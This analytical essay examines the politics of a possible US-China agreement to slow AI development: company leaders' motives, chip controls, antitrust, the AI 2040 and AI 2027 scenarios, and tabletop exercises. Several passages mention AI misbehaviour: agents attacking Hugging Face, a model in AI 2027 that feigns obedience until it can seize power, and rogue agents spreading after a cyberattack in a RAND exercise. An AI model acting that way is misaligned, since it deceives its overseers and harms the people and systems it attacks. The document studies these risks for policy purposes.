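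Amodei set out his own plan on 12 September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He was worried that AI had begun to speed up its own development, and that a more capable group of agents could do far more damage than the ones that attacked Hugging Face in July. The plan has three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators roughly the same access as its employees.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of development.
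3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously the difficulty of checking compliance.

Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. The second would need an exemption from antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors. The third could range from a ban on using AI to make biological weapons to a full pause. Amodei wrote that coordination would give companies time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI".

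Altman agreed that companies needed to pace development and said OpenAI would also admit outside evaluators. Musk wrote "Dario is right", but Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he later said research was unlikely to slow down, though companies could choose not to release new capabilities. This is a more limited kind of restraint, because a company could still use an unreleased model to build a better one. Miller's (2026) *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also endorsed a version of the plan.

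Zuckerberg disagreed with the call for an industry-wide slowdown, although Meta AI's chief scientist had signed the July letter. Zuckerberg may think the danger is smaller, but he may also have a commercial motive. If OpenAI and Anthropic are ahead, as Alberto thinks, a limit that kept every company in its current position would be worse for Meta than for them.

The proposals became more specific on 30 November. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei asked Congress for compulsory risk assessments, independent testing and embedded evaluators. He also wanted a 60-to-90-day waiting period to prevent a model from building its own successor without human involvement. A few hours later, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than humans a superintelligence could become, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence*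 (2026). Laws like these could give a president the authority to enforce promises to Beijing.

### Developers and chip suppliers want different deals

Nvidia makes money when other companies build more data centres, whichever of them wins the race. Suppose limits on AI development in both countries would cost it 10 in lost sales, while permission to sell more chips to China would bring in 15. Nvidia would oppose the limits alone but support a deal that combined them with chip sales. It would gain most from the chip sales without the limits.

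Anthropic wants tighter chip controls. It has published two scenarios for 2028, one in which democracies have a commanding lead and one in which China is close behind, and argues that tighter controls would help to bring about the first. Amodei also wants action against model theft and unauthorised distillation (training a model on the outputs of another company's model), according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*.

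Chhabra (2025), Anthropic's head of national security policy, told the Senate that computing power was the only important resource for AI in which China meaningfully lagged. If so, tighter chip controls protect the American lead. They also hurt Anthropic's Chinese competitors, so the company's support for the controls doesn't show whether it cares more about security or profit.

A president who loosened the chip controls, as Beijing wants, might gain Nvidia's support but lose Anthropic's. The administration could therefore get very different advice depending on which company it listened to.

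The New Indian Express criticises Amodei for wanting the United States to both slow down and widen its lead over China. Citing the model by Roussel and colleagues, it argues that a country that is behind stops racing when it becomes more afraid of a catastrophe, not when it has fewer chips. McGuire, by contrast, thinks that China would have more reason to accept limits if it were further behind. Alberto reports that Global Times, a Chinese Communist Party newspaper, called Amodei's proposal an attempt to curb China's AI development. This reaction suggests that the chip controls could make Beijing less willing to discuss the rest of Amodei's plan.

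### Have the companies made sacrifices?

A company loses little by publicly supporting a slowdown if nothing happens afterwards. Its actions are better evidence of what it wants, at least when they are expensive and outsiders can check them.

Il Foglio's *The vices and virtues of the AI giants* (2026) considers Anthropic's promise to admit outside evaluators credible because it costs money, reduces confidentiality and restricts managers. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* reports that the evaluators would have access to offices, systems and internal risk assessments, and could publish their findings with limited exceptions for confidentiality and security. Il Foglio contrasts this promise with Amodei's other two steps, which would also restrict his competitors.

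The promise's value as evidence will depend on how independent the evaluators are. The American Conservative reports that Anthropic is paying the consultancy Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator. If that is right, Anthropic is making a substantial sacrifice, but Accenture also has a financial reason to please Anthropic.

Anthropic has also delayed the start of pretraining for its next major model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's security and alignment with human values. Pretraining is the expensive stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities. More than 100 employees are moving from capabilities work to safety and security. Smaller research projects are continuing, which will make up for some of the lost time. The company also says it will wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for research on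 more capable ones.

Outsiders can't easily check any of this. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule and only the company can decide when the pause ends. Anthropic was still releasing products, including two new models ten days before it listed its shares on 19 November. Its shares rose about 7% on the morning the delay made headlines, although index funds had to buy them that day anyway.

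Some evidence suggests that the delay is real. Anthropic had already told investors in a share prospectus filed in October that it was delaying pretraining by more than a month, and warned that safety measures could slow it down relative to competitors. Tech Trenches accepts that the company probably did postpone something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

Anthropic may have made a larger sacrifice when it withheld its Mythos model from February to June 2026. Amodei later wrote that the company had probably lost much of a several-month lead as a result. If he is right, the decision is stronger evidence of concern than the six-week delay, but the estimate comes from the person whose motives are in question.

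OpenAI's pauses are harder to interpret because they followed an accident. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* reports that after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, the company paused reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding it for good results) and its work on the Astra model. Executives who cared only about profit might also have paused to repair a system that had attacked another company.

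A compulsory pause reveals even less about motives. In June 2026 the White House used export controls to shut down Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, saying that users could get around Fable's safeguards. Thezvi's *AI #173* reports that Amodei had argued a shutdown was unnecessary, and that officials complained he wasn't taking the problem seriously enough. He may have been right about Fable. He generally supports giving regulators the power to block models, but he wouldn't necessarily accept every decision they made.

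Campaign spending shows which AI policies companies and their leaders will pay to support. Anthropic announced in February 2026 that it was giving $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports AI safeguards. Leading the Future, a political group whose early backers included Brockman and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. It opposes a patchwork of state AI laws and prefers a single national framework.

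Brockman could oppose state rules and support national ones without contradicting himself. Judging whether he wants strict national rules would require knowing which federal bills the group supports and which candidates it tries to defeat. Anthropic's donation fits its public position, but politicians who favour AI regulation might also write rules that help the company. Both amounts are early commitments, so they don't show how much either side spent on the midterms.

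### Sincere concern or commercial advantage?

Amodei has a long record of concern about AI safety. He says in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that he was working on AI's risks by 2016, long before he had a company to protect. In 2023, when Anthropic was much smaller, he argued for AI regulation in testimony to a Senate committee. Anthropic has also told investors that its safety measures could cost it revenue.

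But several of Anthropic's calls for restraint have come at convenient times. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) notes that the company reportedly filed to list its shares days before it called for a slowdown in June. The listing in November raised $81.3 billion, and *Part 2* came out 11 days later. A reputation for caution could attract investors, customers and staff.

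Amodei has also changed his mind about slowing down. He writes that a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones. Anthropic has since become one of the leading companies, so it now has more to gain from a limit that preserves everyone's position. His explanation may be true, but we can't tell from his change of mind alone whether the evidence or the company's position mattered more.

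A company leader can also have both motives. In the earlier example, a leader who cares only about their company's profits supports an agreement that binds all three companies, and so does one who also worries about the public. The two leaders differ when they have to decide whether to keep the agreement.

Suppose a company also cares about the public, so it counts an accident as a loss of 350 instead of 60. If the others keep to the limit, cheating is worth 60 − 35 = 25 to this company, less than the 30 it gets from complying. A company that counts only its own loss of 60 gets 54 from cheating. The company that cares about the public would keep to the agreement without inspections, and would slow down even if the others didn't. In this example, any company that counts an accident as a loss of more than 300 would do the same.

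No leading company has slowed down that much on its own, but this doesn't prove that the companies' leaders are unconcerned. The example assumes that every fast company is equally dangerous, whereas Amodei fears that authoritarian governments will control the technology if careful companies don't build it. Someone with that fear might keep racing because of the danger.

Several kinds of evidence would help to separate the two motives:

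- **A limit that hurts the leader.** Support from a company that would lose its lead, or would have to stay behind, is better evidence of concern than support from one whose position the limit protects.
- **Exemptions for small companies.** A company that wants to keep competitors out has a reason to oppose these, while one that is worried only about the most capable models does not.
- **Liability.** A company that is willing to pay for more of the harm it causes is accepting a cost that it can't pass on to its competitors.
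- **Chinese models.** A company that is worried about safety should accept a Chinese model that passes the same tests as its own. One that wants protection would still ask for a ban.
- **Private lobbying.** Drafts and meeting records could show whether a company tried to weaken a bill that it praised in public.

None of these tests is decisive. For example, a company might oppose liability because it thinks courts would misjudge complicated accidents, or oppose an exemption because it believes small companies can also build dangerous models. Several results pointing the same way would be more convincing than any single one.

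### How companies can help or block a deal

Companies can influence an agreement before anyone signs it because officials need their technical advice. Altman said in July that he had talked with White House officials about slowing AI development. A company that helps define which models are too capable or which training methods count as dangerous may be able to choose a definition that affects its competitors more than itself.

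*A Game-Theoretic Framework for AI Governance* (Zhang, Yue and Fang, 2022) models regulation as a game in which one player moves first and the other responds. In the game, companies want to earn as much as possible from AI, while regulators want to limit the harm without discouraging innovation. A regulator that moves first should choose its rule by predicting how companies will respond.

In the earlier example, a company gains 24 by cheating while the others keep to the limit. If inspectors have a 40% chance of catching it, a fine of 60 is enough to cancel that gain on average. If the company can hide its work and reduce this chance to 10%, the fine has to be 240. A regulator that overestimates how often its inspectors catch cheating could therefore set a fine too low to deter it.

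Inspectors also need access to company buildings and records because, as The New Indian Express points out, a computing centre training a new model looks the same from outside as one answering users' questions. Embedded evaluators could tell the difference, but Beijing might not trust evaluators that an American company had chosen and paid. American executives would probably resist letting Chinese inspectors see how their models work. The two sides might need evaluators whom both governments trusted and who reported only whether a company had broken the rules.

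American companies may not be legally free to slow down together. A court could treat an agreement between competitors to delay better products as an illegal restriction on competition. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) examines this issue. *AI Pacing Agreements* says that existing legal exemptions offer only partial protection, and warns about lawsuits and directors' duties to their companies. An executive who cites these risks as a reason to wait for Congress could be sincere or could be making an excuse.

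If Congress made a limit compulsory, companies would no longer need an agreement among themselves. But a company that disliked the law could challenge it in court and delay a US-China agreement that depended on it. It could also lobby senators before they voted.

The government has powers of its own. In June, the White House used export controls to shut down two of Anthropic's models, and MacCarthy describes this use of the controls as a de facto licensing system for American AI models. The system is less suited to enforcing a limit on development, because it controls who can use a model rather than whether a company can train one. A company that lost permission to release a model could still use it internally to build the next one.

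## How do written scenarios portray the people who make the deal?

Some researchers explore a possible US-China agreement by writing a scenario, a story in which presidents, legislators and company leaders act year by year. A scenario has to include a reason for everything these people do, whereas a game-theory model needs only their payoffs. The events also have to follow an order that could really happen.

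*AI 2040*, published by the American nonprofit AI Futures Project in July 2026, is one of the most detailed scenarios. In the story, companies would build superintelligence in 2030 if they kept going as fast as they could. The American and Chinese governments instead make a deal, called Plan A, to slow down, and superintelligence arrives in 2040.

### Is Plan A a prediction?

The group describes Plan A as a recommendation plausible enough to aim for, rather than a prediction. The group's executive director, the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, told the legal publication Lawfare that the story "just sort of assumes the government does what we recommend that they do".

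In the Plan A scenario, Americans make only good choices, while people in other countries follow their own interests and try to thwart the United States when that benefits them. The blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote a small part of the scenario, explains this rule in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The deal begins when a "hypothetical wise statesman president" proposes it to China. The scenario therefore can't be evidence that a president would make the offer, and at most it can show what might follow if one did.

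Published accounts differ on how likely the authors think Plan A is. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, reports that individual authors gave it a 3–15% chance of happening, and that they estimated about a 48% chance of the agreement collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), who summarise a long interview with Kokotajlo, give 5–20% for Plan A "or something like it", and the looser wording may explain part of the gap. Kokotajlo's own estimate rose from 15% to 18% after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, according to his Lawfare interviewer.

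The people who recommend Plan A don't expect it to happen. If it has a 15% chance of happening and then a 52% chance of lasting ten years in good shape, the chance of both is about 8%. If it has a 3% chance of happening, the chance of both is less than 2%.

### From alarm to a deal

Congress acts first, passing an AI Transparency Act in 2027 because its members have become alarmed about AI. The act changes little, and Kokotajlo calls it one of several useful reforms that do not stop the race.

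In one scenario, AI is the biggest issue in the presidential election by 2028. The data centres under construction cost twice as much as the US military budget, and power is becoming concentrated among the president and a few technology executives, according to a summary by the company SmarterX. Reporters and voters keep asking both candidates what they will do about AI, so the candidates propose increasingly dramatic ideas and end up debating five plans. The last column of this table adds the people whose cooperation each plan would depend on.

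| Plan | What the United States does | Whose cooperation it needs |
|---|---|---|
| D | Races as fast as it can | The companies, which are already racing |
| C | Gives up a few months of its lead to work on safety | American companies |
| B | Slows down a little and holds China back, with export controls or even sabotage | American companies, allies and the armed forces |
| A | Agrees with China on a slowdown that each side can verify | American companies, Congress, China and the countries that make chips |
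| S | Agrees with China to shut AI development down | The same people as Plan A, for a much larger sacrifice |

Kokotajlo and his co-authors don't say who wins the election, but the winner carries out the plan they campaigned on, which in the main story is Plan A. The new president has watched a series of frightening incidents and concludes that the government has no control over AI while the race continues. Advisers warn that if the United States slows down alone, China will take the lead. So in 2029 the president proposes joint regulation to Beijing, and Beijing agrees.

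The two governments then track down nearly all the world's AI chips and move them to data centres that both can inspect. Companies must publish how they train their models, but customers' conversations with those models stay private. Thomas Larsen, who led the project, told Axios' *First look* (2026) that he wants AI development to take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year".

Every American in this sequence acts out of alarm about AI or fear of China. None of them is motivated by campaign donations, a place in history or denying the other party a victory. The deal comes in 2029, under Donald Trump's successor, so the story doesn't depend on what Trump wants. A reader of Astral Codex Ten suggested that such a deal would take a right-wing president, as Nixon's opening to China did. Mattes and Weeks found this hawk's advantage in their experiment, but the scenario would work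 the same way with a dove as president.

The election is the easiest step to compare with real politics. Axios' *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI* (2026) reported in August that likely Democratic candidates for president were avoiding Senator Bernie Sanders's proposal to pause AI. The pollster Adam Carlson thought this was a mistake, because Vice President JD Vance could support a moratorium on data centres before they did. Midterm candidates from both parties had been quicker to support a pause in building data centres, because voters had turned sharply against the centres.

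So the pressure predicted in the scenario for 2028 had partly arrived by 2026, but it was about data centres. A presidential candidate could respond by promising to stop construction, without mentioning superintelligence or China. A reader who commented on the AI Futures Project's announcement suggested that a promise to have the government take over the AI companies would also be popular. He thought this would beat any of the five plans in an election, and doubted that a government frightened enough to make a deal with China would leave superintelligence in private hands.

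Kokotajlo later told Lawfare that he may regret writing a story in which nothing important happens until the deal with China. He thinks it is easier for the United States to regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match its rules, whereas opponents of concessions to China say the United States can't regulate its companies until China does the same. Kokotajlo also says Chinese progress depends heavily on American progress, so slowing the American companies would slow the Chinese ones too.

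The change would also make the president's promises more credible. If Congress had already passed limits on AI companies, Beijing would have less reason to fear that the president would be blocked at home from keeping a promise. But the story would then depend much more on Congress, whose members would have to accept limits before knowing whether China would reciprocate.

### Leaders who have no special wisdom

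AI 2027, which Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues published in April 2025, is instead a forecast. At each point they wrote down what they thought was most likely to happen next, and they hoped the result would "rhyme with reality". In the scenario, company leaders automate AI research in 2027, and AI then improves too fast for governments to keep up.

In the story, a whistleblower reveals that the leading American company's newest model may be working against the people who built it. A committee of company leaders and government officials has to decide whether to keep using the model, knowing that China is only a few months behind. The scenario has two endings. If the committee continues, the AI pretends to obey until it is powerful enough to stop pretending, and humanity dies out. If the committee slows down, humans keep control, but a very small group ends up with most of the power.

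The people on this committee know about the danger and aren't unusually reckless. Those who want to continue fear what will happen if China wins. In AI 2040, the same fear leads a president to offer China a deal. A modeller who knew only that American leaders feared losing to China therefore couldn't predict which of the two stories would happen. The modeller would also need to know whether the leaders thought China would accept a deal, whether anyone could verify it, and how much time they had.

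*The Scramble*, another scenario, starts from a hurried presidential decision. This is a weaker assumption than a wise president, since a frightened or badly advised president could also decide in a hurry. But haste would make a deal with China harder to check. Alexander says the equipment for monitoring data centres would take one or two years to get ready, so a president who signed within weeks would have to rely on China's word until then. A sceptical senator would be unlikely to accept that.

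### Why would Beijing accept?

AI 2040 takes the liberty of giving the United States a wise president, but it aims to portray China's leaders believably. Alexander gives two reasons to expect Beijing to agree. Chinese leaders would share some American worries, because AI would be disrupting their society too and they couldn't rule out a catastrophe. They would also be losing the race, so a deal that turned it into a tie would leave them better off.

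The second reason seems to conflict with the model by Roussel and colleagues, in which the country that is behind sometimes races while the leader pauses. But the deal in Plan A is different. American companies have to publish their training methods and Chinese companies have time to catch up, so China wouldn't have to stay in second place. A government that expected to lose the race would have a better chance of reaching the front by signing than by racing.

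Beijing also has to believe that Washington won't cheat. In the scenario, cheating would achieve little. Kokotajlo and his co-authors estimate that inspectors could account for about 98.5% of existing chips, and that a secret project using the rest would need more than ten years to build a decisive weapon. This would reassure China as much as it reassured the United States.

The argument is weaker if Chinese leaders don't think they are losing. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* puts the American lead in AI at perhaps eight months and says it is unclear whether that will grow or shrink. China leads in batteries, electricity generation, industrial robots and many other technologies. The essay doubts that a confident, rising power would agree within a few years to one of the most intrusive deals in history to save itself from decline.

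Kokotajlo conceded much of this in a comment. There is much less reason to expect China to want a deal if it catches up, or if it doesn't realise that a gap of a few months could be fatal. But he added that the United States would then have more reason to want one, because the side that is falling behind generally does.

His reply makes a deal possible under more conditions, but it doesn't guarantee that both governments will want one at the same time. A clear American lead makes Beijing more willing and Washington less so, and a close race has the opposite effect. Both might also think they are ahead, in which case neither would feel much pressure. The scenario avoids this problem because the United States has a large lead and a president willing to give it up.

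### Is the American side too simple?

Friedman's main complaint about the politics is that the American side is "flattened". In the scenario, a single alarmed president picks a strategy and quickly directs the laboratories, reorganises the data centres, negotiates inspections and commits the country to an international system for ten years. In reality, he writes, private companies own the laboratories and data centres, Congress controls the money, courts decide property and constitutional claims, and states influence energy and construction.

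He also thinks Plan A gives each country the other's strengths, because the United States suddenly directs industry as the Chinese government can and China becomes as open to auditors as an American institution might be.

Defenders of Plan A can reply that a recommendation is allowed to assume good choices. This is a fair reply to the objection that no president would make the offer. It is less convincing on Friedman's point, because even a wise president would need the courts, Congress and the companies to cooperate. Under Alexander's rule, all of America makes good choices, so the scenario assumes this cooperation too, which is a much larger assumption than a wise president alone.

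The companies may be the hardest to include. Amodei wanted a slowdown that kept both the companies' commercial advantage and the American lead. Plan A would sacrifice both by making the companies publish their research and letting competitors in other countries catch up, so a company leader could sincerely support a slowdown and still fight Plan A in court.

Kokotajlo describes a less centralised process in the interview that Rodriguez and Cox summarise. He compares it to US-Soviet cooperation in the Second World War, and expects hundreds of officials on each side to be in constant contact rather than two leaders signing a treaty and going home. This process is closer to how governments work, but it gives more officials a chance to delay or weaken the deal. The wartime allies also had an enemy that was already attacking them. Officials who disagree about whether AI is dangerous would have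 less reason to put up with each other.

Friedman's other criticism is that two countries can fear the same danger and still not agree on a deal. They also care about who keeps the lead, who sees the research, who decides what is too dangerous and who gains most after the slowdown. Giving China access to American algorithms makes the deal attractive in Beijing, but may make it unacceptable in Washington.

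The problem appears even in a simple example with invented numbers. Sole control of the best AI is worth 100 to a country, an equal share is worth 50, and coming second is worth nothing. If the two countries race, there is a 20% chance of a catastrophe, which is worth −L to each of them. If there is no catastrophe, the United States wins 80% of the time. Racing is then worth 64 − 0.2L to the United States and 16 − 0.2L to China.

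| | L = 50 | L = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Racing, for the United States | 54 | 44 |
| Racing, for China | 6 | −4 |
| An equal share, for either country | 50 | 50 |

China prefers an equal share to a race whichever value of L is right. An American president who puts L at 100 does too, and offers China a tie, but a pivotal senator who puts L at 50 would rather race. A split of 60 to 40 in America's favour would satisfy all three, though the president didn't offer it. That split might also be hard to arrange. Friedman thinks Beijing would see any deal that preserved a decisive American advantage as a way of holding China down.

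Kokotajlo thinks superintelligence could end American democracy by giving one president or company control over everyone else. This argument might persuade the senator without any change in the terms, because she would value an American victory less if she thought she might have no power after it. If she valued it at 80 instead of 100, racing would be worth about 41 to her when L is 50, and she would accept the tie. A company head who expected to be the one in control would have no reason to value victory less.

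Friedman would prefer to start with narrow obligations, limited inspections and concessions that either side could take back, along with domestic laws that could survive a change of president. He sees Plan A as a possible distant result of such steps. Each decision-maker would have to agree to less at any one time. But if superintelligence is only a few years away, a gradual approach might not produce any limits on development before it arrives.

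### What happens when the two sides disagree?

Plan A would need leaders to keep cooperating long after they signed it. In one episode, set in 2031, a Chinese company makes progress on continual learning, which would let an AI system pick up new abilities after its release. Chinese regulators think this is fine. American regulators want to ban it, because their safety checks depend on a model staying the same after testing. The president calls Xi Jinping, and they bargain, threaten and yell at each other. Xi finally agrees to a ban as long as the United States adopts one too.

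*Is it Actually a Deal?* argues that this leaves out half of what an agreement is for. Governments sign agreements partly so that they can settle later disputes through a procedure rather than a contest of strength, as members of the World Trade Organization were meant to do. Plan A has detailed rules for monitoring how each side uses its chips, but the two sides can settle a dispute over what to allow only by bargaining or, as a last resort, by using their power to destroy each other's data centres.

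Plan A deliberately gives both governments this power, through kill switches in the new data centres, because a deal that lasted several years would leave the world with far more computing power than before. Kokotajlo guesses that 100 times as much would make AI research about ten times faster, so if the deal broke down, the new race would be much more dangerous than the old one. Another version puts American data centres in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada, where the other side could easily seize them. He calls this mutually assured compute destruction, and thinks it would be less likely to start a war than missile strikes on data centres.

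Kokotajlo replied to the essay that he and his co-authors had debated how much structure to include, and that he would welcome proposals for a better procedure. He thinks that even without one, openness about research and the ability to destroy data centres would be a significant improvement on the present situation.

The essay's author replied that governments might refuse to sign for this reason. The danger from AI is uncertain and spread over many years, whereas the kill switches would immediately put a country's economy at its rival's mercy. China might worry that an unstable American president would use them for reasons unrelated to AI. American officials might worry that China, if it depended less on AI chips, could gain an advantage by destroying both countries' data centres.

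The personality of a single leader can therefore change what the other country will accept. If Beijing thinks there is a 2% chance each year that an American president will use the switches without a good reason, the chance of this happening at least once in ten years is about 18%. At 0.5% a year, it is about 5%. A deal lasting from 2029 to 2040 would continue through the elections of 2032 and 2036, so Chinese leaders would be judging presidents who had not yet been elected.

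A wise president in 2029 would do little to reassure them about this. It might help if several officials had to agree before the switches were used, or if the two governments first had to take a dispute to a panel. But a president who had to wait for permission might be too slow to stop a real race to superintelligence, which would make the threat a weaker deterrent. According to the essay, nuclear deterrence has the advantage that radar can detect a missile launch, while experts might disagree about whether a dangerous AI project had begun.

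### What can a scenario test?

Writing a scenario is a good way to find out whether the steps of a plan fit together. *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* (2025), an earlier post by the AI Futures Project, recommends trying to write a plausible story in which a proposal makes the world better. This can expose gaps in a plan. For example, Kokotajlo says the kill switches solve a problem that the rest of the plan would create, the build-up of computing power while the deal lasts. Someone who had only written "the two countries should slow down" might never have noticed that problem.

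A writer whose scenario has the president make a deal in 2029 also has to say when Congress votes on the funding and how the companies respond. If there is no good answer, either the plan needs changing or the scenario needs another character.

A scenario can't show how likely people are to have the motives it gives them. The president in AI 2040 cares about a catastrophe because the writers chose that motive. Extra detail can make a story more convincing while making it less probable, because more things have to happen. Suppose the deal requires that AI dominates the election, the winner wants a deal, Beijing accepts, Congress pays for it and the companies comply. If each step had an 80% chance once the earlier ones had happened, the chance of all five happening would be about a third.

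A reader can test how much a story depends on a motive by changing the motive and rewriting what follows. If the president mainly wanted a legacy, he or she might accept a joint statement that let both leaders claim success. The story could still have a signing ceremony in 2029, but neither country would have to let inspectors into its data centres.

Kokotajlo wants policymakers to go further and play their plans out against opponents who are trying to defeat them, as military planners do. His example is the Japanese navy, which rehearsed its attack on Midway in 1942. In one rehearsal, the person playing the Americans had a fleet waiting to the north and destroyed the Japanese force. The planners dismissed the result because they assumed the Americans didn't know about the attack.

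## What do tabletop exercises and AI simulations show about these actors?

The author of a written scenario decides what every character does. In a tabletop exercise, people play leaders, firms or states and make those decisions themselves, often while trying to defeat one another. Some researchers now give these roles to AI systems as well.

### How an exercise turns motives into moves

The Sigma war games of 1964 simulated the conflict in Vietnam. According to the Hoover Institution, one team in the first game played the United States and South Vietnam, another played North Vietnam and the Viet Cong, and a third played communist China. Each team read an opening scenario, then sent messages describing its military and political actions. A control team of experts judged those moves, updated the scenario and began the next round.

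A team that plays a whole government resembles the single player in the game-theory models, although its members can argue before they move. To represent domestic decision-makers separately, the organisers have to split the American team and give its members different goals.

Suppose an exercise covers the treaty in the earlier strictness example. The president wants a signed deal before he leaves office, the senator will lose her seat if she accepts anything stricter than 40, and the company head's laboratory is two months from a breakthrough. These facts are in written briefs, and each player sees only their own. In the first round, the president makes Beijing an offer while the company head decides whether to tell him about the breakthrough. A referee then rolls dice to decide whether Chinese inspectors have noticed anything, tells each player what their character would know, and starts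 the second round.

The briefs replace the payoffs in a mathematical model, and the dice replace its probabilities. But the players can think of moves that the organisers left out. For instance, the company head might leak the president's offer to the senator, hoping she will denounce it before Beijing can reply.

### A cautious Washington and a cautious Beijing

The AI Futures Project runs exercises as well as writing scenarios. One participant has described two of them in a published account.

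In the first game, which resembled Plan A, the US executive branch was much more worried about AI and much more competent than the players expected it to be in reality. It led an international agreement to pause AI for as long as possible, and the human players won easily. In the second, called "Optimal China", Beijing was the worried and competent government, and it considered both a catastrophe and American dominance of AI unacceptable. The people playing AI companies, safety advocates and Europe acted roughly as they expected the real ones to. Another person played the AI systems, whose goals came from a range that included harmful and harmless ones, and the AIs won easily.

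The participant attributes the difference to the two countries' outside options. The United States has more computing power and more influence abroad. In the first game, it could have refused a deal and probably won the race, at some risk of losing control to AI, so China was happy with almost any agreement that gave it a share of the future. China made a counterproposal but couldn't even persuade Brazil to support it, because Brazil was afraid to oppose the United States. In the second game, the American government and the leading company didn't care about the risk of losing control, so China had nothing to offer them.

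Kokotajlo thinks China could have played more boldly and pushed for a deal earlier. The game began only about nine months before superintelligence, which left China little time. He would like to try the game again.

China's brief may have mattered as much as its lack of leverage. In the earlier example of two countries sharing control of AI, racing is worth 54 to an American president who puts L at 50. That president would reject an equal share, worth 50, but accept an 80% share, worth 80. China would still do better with the other 20% than by racing, which is worth 6 to it at the same L and less if it fears a catastrophe more. So in the example China could offer to accept second place, but a player whose brief says that American dominance is unacceptable can't easily make that offer.

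Each game was played only once, and the account comes from one person, who has kept the participants' roles confidential. If the briefs had no effect and each game was equally likely to go either way, this pair of results would still occur one time in four.

The second game did turn up some things that a two-country model would miss. During a power struggle inside an American AI company, it mattered who physically controlled the computers and who wrote the AI systems' standing instructions, so even a company may not act as one player in a crisis.

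Missile strikes also destroyed many of the world's data centres, which made Taiwan's chip factories more important. If the world's AI chips amount to 40 months of Taiwanese production, one month's output adds 2.5% to the total. After strikes destroy three-quarters of the chips, it adds 10%. An agreement that both governments liked the day before the strikes might no longer suit either of them.

### What players do when they run a company

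*Intelligence Rising* is an older exercise about an AI race between governments and companies. In October 2024 its developers published a study based on the experience of the facilitators who had run 43 games over four years. The findings depend on what the facilitators noticed rather than on a controlled experiment.

Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game* (2025) describes a game that typically has four teams. The company teams generally ended up racing each other. They often stressed safety to governments but gave it a low priority internally. Government teams that thought they were falling behind sometimes used military force to stop the leader from deploying radically transformative AI, and the developers have become more worried about this over time.

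The facilitators could compare what a company's players told the government with what they then did. Outsiders can rarely do this with real companies, as the dispute over Anthropic's six-week delay shows. But a player who neglects safety may only be acting out a belief about how companies behave. A player who orders a missile strike risks nothing, so the players' military attacks are weak evidence that a real president would order one.

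The study also predates 2026, when Anthropic withheld its Mythos model for months. That decision is an exception to the tendency the facilitators described, for companies to talk about safety without acting on it, but it doesn't refute their observation.

### Officials in one room

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-hour exercise that RAND ran four times, beginning in spring 2025. The participants played members of the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the senior officials who advise the president. A facilitator played the National Security Advisor, who chairs the meeting.

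In the first turn, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots and infrastructure has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. The officials discuss the options their staffs have prepared and decide what to recommend to the president. In the second turn, a week later, they learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack and have spread around the world.

The players' approach to China depended on whom they blamed for the attack. If China had launched it, they considered it an act of war and wanted to get ahead of Chinese action elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, the players wanted China in a broad coalition. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted to work quickly with Beijing to lock down networks. They could not prepare for a conflict over Taiwan and cooperate closely with China at the same time.

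This suggests that China could use the incident channel the two governments have agreed on to report early any similar attacks on its own systems. Such a report could make American officials less likely to blame Beijing, if they believed it.

A second RAND scenario deals more directly with the race. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of the scenario. US intelligence learns that China plans to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. A leading American company then says it has crossed a threshold it considers AGI, and asks for government support.

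Participants who worried most about falling behind China wanted to hold back its progress or speed up America's, while those who worried most about safety were willing to give up some of America's advantage to reach an understanding with Beijing. The race-or-pause game predicts this split between people who assign different values to L. Here the participants were all advising the same president about the same reports, so the split is evidence against treating even the executive branch as one player.

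The participants also disagreed about how long an advantage from reaching AGI first would last. Those who expected a real first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have required bypassing the government's usual procedures. Officials who think there is no time for those procedures would also have little reason to wait for the Senate.

RAND's design leaves out much of the bargaining over a treaty. In the Robot Insurgency runs, nobody played Congress, a company, Beijing or the president, who received advice. Participants represented the responsibilities of a post and did not have to imitate anyone who had held it, so the exercise can show what a Treasury Secretary might worry about but not what Scott Bessent would do.

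Girven, a member of the RAND team, writes that the goal of the exercises is preparedness rather than prediction, and counts 52 runs of nine scenarios over about a year. RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* now says it has run hundreds of simulations. The reports mostly recommend ways for the government to prepare. For example, *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) proposes better biological surveillance and early-warning systems.

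### Language models as stand-ins for leaders

Exercises with human players take a lot of people's time. Having language models make the decisions takes less. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, 2026) used four models in a simple game about war: GPT-5 and GPT-5 Mini from OpenAI, Sonnet from Anthropic and Gemini from Google.

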